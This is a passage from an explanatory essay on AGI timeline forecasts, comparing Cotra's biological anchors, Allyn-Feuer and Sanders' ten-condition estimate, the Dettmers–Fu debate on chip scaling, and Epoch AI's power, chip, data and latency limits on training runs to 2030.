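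Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's treatment of progress in algorithms as a steady reduction in the computing power needed for a fixed task. By that logic, he said, the techniques of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power, which nobody believes. A chess comparison by Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, shows that the size of the reduction depends on how hard the task is. Modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. But the old algorithms would have needed so much more computing power to play at the level of 2015 that it was basically impossible.

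Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that if training one gigantic model would eventually produce transformative AI, the date when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He considered this method unusually crude, so somebody may well find a cheaper one first.

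This is a good answer if the estimate is only an upper limit. Such a limit assumes only that enough brute force would succeed, so it can hold even if machines don't think like brains. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so he had little reason to dispute the limit. But his objection still applies to the result as a best guess, which is how many readers took the 2052 date, and Cotra herself used the result as her central estimate.

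### Which numbers were wrong

Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he judged Cotra's median to be about twenty years too late. AGI had not arrived, so he was comparing Cotra's forecast with other forecasts, but he could check the growth rates behind it against data.

For these he used a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared Epoch AI's measurements with Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

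| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation, which was impressive because in 2020 the most expensive training run had cost a few million dollars at most. Her model left out the growing length of training runs, but algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Effective compute takes nearly 22 years to rise by 12 orders of magnitude if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

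Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general AI. Later research suggested that progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and can be ten times faster on hard ones. Christiano's chess result was much the same. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the study would have given efficiency growth of about 1.7-fold a year, far below the measured rate.

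She had warned in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist had briefly noted the same weakness in a critique that was mostly about Moore's law.

The anchors drew most of the ridicule but turned out to matter much less. Alexander notes that if you remove all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Years earlier, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had rerun Cotra's model with his own inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and settled on a median of 2030 or earlier. He also thought her model was overconfident, because it used fixed values for key growth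 rates instead of ranges. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's date in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over that rate because hardly any other research on it existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra shortened her timeline by about a decade in 2022, citing several changes to the model, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So she had some freedom, though this isn't evidence that she used it to reach a particular date. Forecasters with this many uncertain inputs can adjust them towards a familiar date without noticing.

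The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not replaced existing methods by 2026, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also said that her date was more likely to be too late than too early, and on present forecasts he was right.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI. The judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that these estimates were much too high. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI product work at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders had a doctorate in applied physics, had advised semiconductor companies, and was working at OpenAI.

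By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. This is stricter than the usual meaning of either AGI or transformative AI. An AI that did every desk job but could not repair a pipe would fail their test. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the ones before it had come true:

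| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
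| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the hourly cost the lowest probability on the list, 16%. They estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years, partly because chips were approaching the physical limits of semiconductors. Software would have to make up the other three, so AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the computation they attributed to the brain. They were 80% sure that AGI's computing needs would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. On a bell curve of that width, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about one in six, close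 to their 16%.

Their estimate for chips and power depends on the same unknown. They thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, but nearly impossible if it needed a billion. For a rough sense of scale, TSMC's packaging lines could handle about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would take about six weeks, and a billion would take about 1,200 years.

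### Does the multiplication make the answer too low?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach 10%, the conditions would need to average 79%, and theirs average 58%. They argue that the low result is fair if every condition is necessary. The result would be too low if they overlooked a second route that let AI developers get around one of the conditions, because that condition should not be on the list. The five research routes in the earlier example had good odds together because any one of them would be enough.

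They reply that the conditions are generic and assume no particular algorithm. The only firm technical assumption is that AGI in 2043 would run on ordinary transistors made in expensive fabs. That seems right for most of the conditions. The one about robots is more doubtful, because AI that did all desk work might well transform the economy without them, but removing it raises the result only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Even if both chip conditions (cost and production) were certain to be met, the result would be 5.4%. A critic would have to disagree about several conditions at once to reach the judges' range.

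The second objection is that the conditions are correlated. A world that has invented AGI will probably spend far more on chip factories, and cheap AGI needs fewer chips. If the ten figures had been estimated without assuming that the earlier conditions were met, the combined probability could be as high as 16%, which is the figure for the cost condition and the lowest on the list. It would be that high if every world that met the cost condition also met all the others.

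Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took account of this by assuming much faster construction of fabs and power plants, and cheaper chips, than they would have otherwise. They also argue that some correlations run the other way, because a country that sees a rival invent AGI might start a war, and frightened voters might demand regulation. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't establish whether they adjusted enough. The condition about algorithms also combines early and late invention in a single figure for "by 2043", though the later conditions are much more likely to be met if the algorithms come early. Inventing them in 2030 would leave companies thirteen years for everything else, and expensive early AGI could help with the work, while inventing them in 2042 would leave almost no time.

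### How much computing power a working AGI would use

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. Cotra used 10¹⁵ for the brain and 10¹⁶ for an AI that could match it. The brain estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000.

They disagreed much less about hardware. Cotra's halving every 2.5 years makes computation 64 times cheaper in 15 years, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for up to a hundredfold improvement. Her price trend has also held up fairly well. It implies that a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2026, so each estimate can be turned into an hourly cost:

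| FLOP per second for one human equivalent | Hourly cost in 2026 | Year it falls below $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Cotra) | about $70 | about 2030 |
| 10²⁰ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | about $700,000 | about 2063 |
| 10²¹ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | about $7 million | about 2071 |

These dates assume that prices keep falling at the same rate and that AGI needs exactly as much computation as each estimate implies. They leave out gains from better algorithms, which would bring all three forward.

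Current AI systems give some reason to prefer the lower figure. When xAI's Colossus opened, its 100,000 Nvidia chips could together perform about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By the higher estimates, that is enough to run at most one AI worker. But a data centre of that size can serve a great many users at once, with models that already complete some programming tasks that take a person hours. Those tasks must therefore need far less than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

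Models still can't do most jobs from start to finish, however, and the missing abilities could be the ones that need the most computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this by leaving a wide margin in both directions, but they centred it on their own estimate of the brain's computing power. Centring the same margin on Cotra's 10¹⁶ would have raised the chance of meeting their cost condition from 16% to roughly two in three, with the same expectations for chips.

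## The case that AI chips have nearly stopped improving

Cotra, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders all expected computation to keep getting cheaper, by a factor of up to 100 in 15 years. Tim Dettmers thinks most of that improvement is already over. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where he looks for ways to run AI models on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. In his view, the gains since then have come from features that designers can add only once. He gave scaling one more year, perhaps two, which means until the end of 2026 or 2027.

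### Dettmers's argument

A computer has to bring data to where the arithmetic happens and then combine it. Smaller transistors have made the arithmetic much more efficient, but they have helped much less with moving the data, because the resources this takes depend on distance. By Dettmers's account, they grow with the square of the distance. A bigger memory takes up more room, so much of it is further from the processor, and designers have to choose between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Adding more arithmetic units doesn't help if the memory can't supply them with data fast enough.

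In *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, Dettmers blames forecasters' neglect of physical constraints on a mixture of Oxford philosophy and the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist culture.

Dettmers's list of one-off features starts with storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Nvidia then added circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and hardware that fetches data in the background, followed by 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Each halving of precision halves the data a chip has to move, but four bits leaves little room for further halving. Dettmers's own research found that about four bits gives the best trade-off between a model's size and its accuracy, so he thinks there is nothing more to gain from lower precision. He concedes that engineers could still gain a lot from how they connect chips within a rack.

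Dettmers accepts that bigger models are better, but he argues that linear progress requires exponentially more resources. While chips were also improving exponentially, developers could make this progress without multiplying their budgets. If each equal step of improvement takes ten times the computing power of the last and chips stop improving, a developer who spends $1 billion on a training run today has to spend $1 trillion three steps later.

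The arithmetic is right, but falling chip prices have contributed less to recent growth than this implies. Training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year, and a price that halves every 2.5 years accounts for a factor of only 1.3 in that growth. If prices had stopped falling, training compute would still have grown about 2.7-fold a year on the same budgets. Once spending levels off, though, better chips become one of the few remaining sources of growth, and a stall would matter much more.

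### The energy cost of fetching a number

In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy reproduces energy estimates by Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford. The estimates are in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
| Read the smallest on-chip memory | 10 |
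| Read the medium on-chip memory | 20 |
| Read the largest on-chip memory | 100 |
| Read a separate memory chip | 1,300–2,600 |

Reading from a separate memory chip takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication. Each read delivers two 32-bit numbers, so the ratio per number is about half that. These estimates are for older chips and ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory has much shorter wires, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The three on-chip memories use the same basic technology, but reading the largest takes ten times as much energy as reading the smallest because of the effect of size and distance that Dettmers describes.

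The standard remedy is to fetch each number once and use it many times. This works fairly well in training, where the processor applies the same part of the model to thousands of words at once, but it is harder when a model is generating text.

### Why memory limits text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a model has 100 billion one-byte parameters and runs on a chip with roughly the specifications of Nvidia's B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, reads 8 terabytes a second, and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

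Reading 100 gigabytes takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes 0.044 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed would not produce text any faster.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, this makes the fullest use of a GPU. In the example, it would take about 280 users to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

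But the chip must also store a key-value cache for each user's conversation, so that the model doesn't reprocess the whole text for every new token. If each cache takes 5 gigabytes, only 18 users fit in the remaining 92 gigabytes. The chip then reads 190 gigabytes for every round of tokens, and its arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time.

AI agents make this worse because their sessions are long and each step adds to the text the next step must process. Agents use about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that long sessions strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move caches to slower memory.

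### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and helped develop FlashAttention, a widely used method that reduces how much data a chip moves. He is also a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so benefits if customers think more computing is worth buying.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's argument. Training models such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models often uses less than 10%. Existing models also reflected older hardware, because developers had not yet trained any on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips. Fu therefore expected large gains even from chips that already existed.

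DeepSeek's published figures roughly confirm the 20%. The company trained a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 2.66 million chip-hours. Its chips therefore ran at 17% of their theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers, or 35% of their maximum for 16-bit numbers. Part of the unused capacity exists because Nvidia doubled the theoretical maximum by halving the precision, and developers couldn't make full use of the increase. Fu treats the gap as an opportunity, but Dettmers could treat it as evidence for his view, since chips can't use extra arithmetic capacity if memory can't supply the data.

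Better software could speed up training at most fivefold by raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, but no large training run comes close to full utilisation. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta about 40% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A realistic gain is therefore 2- to 2.5-fold. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports a test in which switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made training 1.9 times as fast. If the two gains multiply fully, developers get four to five times as much training from the same chips, which equals a little over a year of growth in training compute at the present rate.

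Fu's headroom is real, but it would take developers only slightly past the earlier of Dettmers's deadlines. They have also nearly exhausted the part that comes from lower numerical precision. Nvidia found that converting one model to its 4-bit format changed most test scores by about a point. With a rival 4-bit format, a model needed 36% more training data to reach the same quality. If the choice of format matters this much at four bits, two-bit formats will probably be difficult to use.

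There is more room for improvement in running models. A chip that uses 5% of its arithmetic capacity could in principle do 20 times as much, but in the worked example faster arithmetic code wouldn't help, because memory is the limit. Engineers have to make the chip move less data for each token. One way is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it can produce several tokens for each reading of its parameters. Four-bit numbers also help, and Nvidia measured up to three times the throughput of 8-bit ones on the same hardware. Dettmers specializes in this kind of saving, and he and Fu disagree mainly about how much of it is left.

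Fu's point about old hardware was good at the time. By January 2026, Nvidia's new B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). So companies were already buying mostly new chips, but the models on sale had been trained on earlier ones.

A similar delay affects the size of models. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued that companies have to ration a very large model through high prices or usage limits until they own enough suitable hardware to serve it. Nesov expected Google's newer systems, which link 256 chips with a total of 50 terabytes of memory, to make models ten times larger practical by around the end of 2026. Even if chip design had stopped in December 2025, models would keep growing for a while, until they reached the largest size that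 the existing chips could practically serve.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), and agreed more about using AI than about chips. Fu said that agents could now help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out operations, which he considers about the hardest test for them. Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. That month Ai2 released a family of coding agents that Dettmers had worked on, built with far fewer resources than the large companies use. Both men thought the value of agents depends heavily on the person directing them, and Fu compared the job to managing interns. Dettmers is sceptical about AGI but considers current AI very useful.

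### Did chips peak in 2018?

Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2018 was the V100. It already had 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory, the first three features on Dettmers's list, so comparing it with the B200 of 2024 leaves those out of the gain. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications:

| | V100 | B200 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 18-fold |
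| Operations per second at lowest listed precision | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 9 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 72-fold |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 8 | 9-fold |
| Power, watts | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3-fold |

The claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is wrong if taken literally. A B200 costs perhaps three to four times as much as a V100 did, so its 16-bit performance per dollar is about five times as high, not counting any gain from lower precision.

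Memory fits his account better. Memory speed per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold between the two chips, doubling about every five years. When work is limited by memory speed, much of the extra arithmetic capacity goes unused.

An older forecast partly supports Dettmers. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of their progress. It predicted that this progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second with 32-bit numbers. The B200 performs about 8 × 10¹³, just below that range. It performs over a hundred times as many 4-bit operations because of lower precision and matrix circuits, which the forecast didn't cover. If Dettmers is right that gains from these are running out too, chips of the present type would have little room left to improve.

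Even then, chip prices could fall. Manufacturers usually make a design more cheaply the longer they produce it, and Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to produce. In the podcast, Dettmers and Fu discussed a future with a wider range of hardware suppliers, and more competition would tend to reduce that margin.

### Chips for agents in 2026

Chips are usually compared by operations per second, which leaves out the part of the machine that Dettmers cares about most. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that also covers memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

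Buying more of the same chips would have raised arithmetic capacity and agent capacity by the same factor, so the difference comes from better chips. If both capacities started the year at 1 and no chips were retired, the year's new chips added 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of agent capacity. That is 2.25 units of agent capacity per unit of arithmetic, so the new chips were more than twice as good at running agents as their arithmetic alone would suggest. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

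Tests of individual systems show larger differences. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, measured how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt of power. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300, a rack of 72 linked chips, ran 61,400 agents per megawatt, about 24 times as many as the 2,600 for its older H200. Koparkar, who works for Nvidia, reports that the next system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token.

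The largest ratios depend heavily on the test conditions. Nvidia obtained the factor of 30 with one model, at a speed of 160 tokens a second for each user. An older system that can barely reach that speed can serve very few users at once, so the ratio shrinks if users accept slower output. The ratio also depends on the size of the model. Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage over an eight-chip H200 server at 15-fold for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 80-fold for one with 2.8 trillion. The 80-fold figure is probably so high because the larger model, which takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, doesn't fit in the H200 server's 1.1 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

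Even if the figures are heavily discounted, these are large gains on work that people buy chips for. By Nvidia's figures, the GB300 produces tokens for as little as a tenth of what they cost on the H200, which is itself several years newer than the supposed peak. These gains contradict Dettmers's view that hardware has little meaningful improvement left, unless one counts only the individual chip and not the rack around it.

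They fit his diagnosis much better. A system that gains this much from memory, lower precision and links between chips must have been bottlenecked by data movement, as he said. He had also named rack design as the exception. Going from eight linked chips to 72 is a ninefold increase, and another ninefold increase would require linking about 650.

Whether engineers will run out of one-off improvements remains in dispute. Dettmers lists six in about a decade, and rack design makes seven. A steady trend can consist entirely of such steps, so their being one-off doesn't show that the trend is ending. Vera Rubin is an early test, because it keeps the previous generation's 4-bit numbers and so can't gain from another halving of precision. Nvidia moved networking circuits onto separate pieces of silicon to make room for more arithmetic, and adopted a new generation of memory that is nearly three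 times as fast, at 22 terabytes a second. The chip also draws more power, so the gain per watt is smaller. But memory speed, which had improved most slowly, has just made an unusually large jump.

Google's chips are improving too. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful than three months earlier.

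### One more year of scaling, or two

The shorter version of Dettmers's prediction is close to its deadline and looks wrong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly sold chips is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. They found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Models have also kept improving, and November's record on Epoch AI's capabilities index was above the earlier trend. The longer version of the prediction runs to the end of 2027 and is still open.

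Better hardware for running agents doesn't automatically help with training. But chips that generate text faster do make reinforcement learning cheaper, because it requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts at each problem.

For the rest of training, data movement does limit scale, because the more chips share a training run, the more data has to pass between them each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes an estimate by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that, with the technology of the time, runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could not finish efficiently within three months. Beyond that size, the chips would spend more time moving data than computing. The limit is about 50 times the size of the largest runs of 2025, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach it around the end of 2028. Letting runs last nine months would raise the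 limit at least threefold and delay reaching it by most of another year. Dettmers's reasoning about data movement therefore does lead to a ceiling on training, but training would reach it a year or two after his later deadline, and only if the links between chips don't improve in the meantime.

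## The case for forecasting from supply, year by year

A limit on moving data between chips matters only if developers reach it before something else stops them. Epoch AI therefore estimates the largest training run that each input would allow in a given year. The lowest of these estimates is the largest run that anyone could carry out that year.

Forecasters who work this way assume by default that training compute will grow fourfold a year for as long as they can identify where the power, chips and data would come from. They generally conclude that supply can support this trend until about 2030. After that, growth has to slow, because a single training run would need too much of the world's electricity, chips and money.

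Epoch AI set out the method in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* in August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six more years would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹. The paper checked whether power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in computation) would allow a run of that size by 2030. It gave each estimate as a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

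### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including servers and cooling, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

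Data centres in the United States had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. If that grew by 15% a year, it would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts.

That is enough, but the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to small changes in either. AI would get about 12 gigawatts if total capacity grew by 10% a year, and about 60 if it grew by 20%. Epoch AI's range for a single training run is 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. One site could probably supply only 1 to 5 gigawatts, so the largest runs would have to use several sites. This seems feasible, since Google has already trained a model across multiple data centres.

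Developers could also pay for new power plants. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of the chips at 2024 prices, and 40% by 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten, and the average wait for a grid connection had reached five years. Epoch AI therefore kept its power estimate cautious by counting only the growth that utilities and analysts already forecast.

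### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 16 million H100s six months at 40% of their theoretical speed. If one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to equal nearly 100 million H100s. Nvidia expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the binding constraints, and packaging capacity had recently grown by 30% to 100% a year. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow at the same rate and that each year's chips would be 44% faster. Under these assumptions, the computing power produced each year is 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's. The actual figure since 2024 has been about 2.5, according to Epoch AI.

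On these assumptions, one developer could use the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s for training, enough for 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a median of 9 × 10²⁹. Silicon wafers were not yet scarce, since 2 million H100s would use about 5% of the capacity of the TSMC production lines that made them. If TSMC used all its most advanced lines for AI chips, and packaging and memory production kept up, the range would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

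### Data

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training data. A common rule of thumb, from research on a model called Chinchilla, is to use 20 tokens per parameter. C is then 0.3 × D², so ten times as much data supports a run a hundred times larger.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion. After allowing for low-quality data and for training on the same data several times, it put the total at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because training computation scales with the square of the data, that range would support runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. These figures exclude AI-generated data, which Epoch AI thought might remove the limit but roughly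 double the computation needed.

Vladimir Nesov expects natural text to run out sooner. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he points out that many models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but requires more data. He estimates that a model using one parameter in 32 might need 240 tokens per active parameter, twelve times the Chinchilla figure.

The same data would then support a run only a twelfth as large. The middle of Epoch AI's range, about 3 quadrillion tokens, would support about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP under Nesov's ratio. Data would be about as tight a constraint as power. Epoch AI had noted that such models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the computation or less, but left this out because the evidence was poor.

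### The latency limit

Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely. The chips process a batch of text in parallel, combine the results into one update of the model, and then start the next batch with the updated model. The batches therefore have to follow one another. So do the model's layers within each batch, because each layer works on the output of the one before. The shortest possible run lasts

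T = t × L × D / B

where t is the delay per layer, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch.

Epoch AI calculated t from measurements. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in a row when the model makes its predictions, and four more when the chips work out the corrections. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, plus 9.2 microseconds for chips in the same server to exchange results. All eight take 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120.

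It then assumed batches of 60 million tokens, as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and 20 training tokens per parameter. The number of layers grows a little more slowly than the cube root of the number of parameters. On these assumptions, the largest model that developers could train in about nine months has 700 trillion parameters. It has around 900 layers, so each batch takes 0.11 seconds, and training takes about 230 million batches. The run uses 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

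The actual limit is lower because a model this large has to be split among many servers, and messages between servers are slower. Each doubling of the number of servers in an exchange adds about 10 microseconds per multiplication. With 16 servers, the delay per layer rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Larger batches would raise the limit, since fewer of them would have to be processed in sequence. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text barely improves it. For its final range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, Epoch AI assumes that the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the model's size, an assumption it calls speculative. Engineers could also raise the limit by connecting more chips within each server, linking servers more directly or using fewer layers.

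The bottom of the range is 15 times larger than the run Epoch AI was testing. At fourfold annual growth, developers would reach it about two years later, in 2032.

The first limit they would meet is the one on data movement in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), where efficiency starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's run is 20 times larger, and Epoch AI still assumes it would reach 40% of theoretical speed. The run is therefore feasible only if links between chips improve a lot by 2030 or developers find ways to use much larger batches.

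### Combining the limits

| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delay of 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

A training run has to stay within all four limits, so Epoch AI combined them in a simulation that drew random values for the uncertain inputs. Epoch linked inputs that tend to move together, such as growth in chip production and in power, since heavy investment in one would probably come with heavy investment in the other. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

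This matches the trend almost exactly and is also the middle of the range for power, measured in orders of magnitude. There would therefore be just enough power for the trend to continue. The median for chips is more than four times higher. But Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand, because the United States had added 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, whereas a few companies make all the advanced chips.

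### Later estimates

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest training runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Each would need about 10 gigawatts of power and chips costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI again found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before then. It named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

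Epoch AI also worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, on a forecast of how much power the largest runs would use. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In the past, compute grew about fourfold a year while runs became 26% longer and hardware 40% more efficient, so power grew by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. EPRI and Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Shorter runs need more power at any one time to do the same amount of computing, so they forecast that power would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. The largest run would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025.

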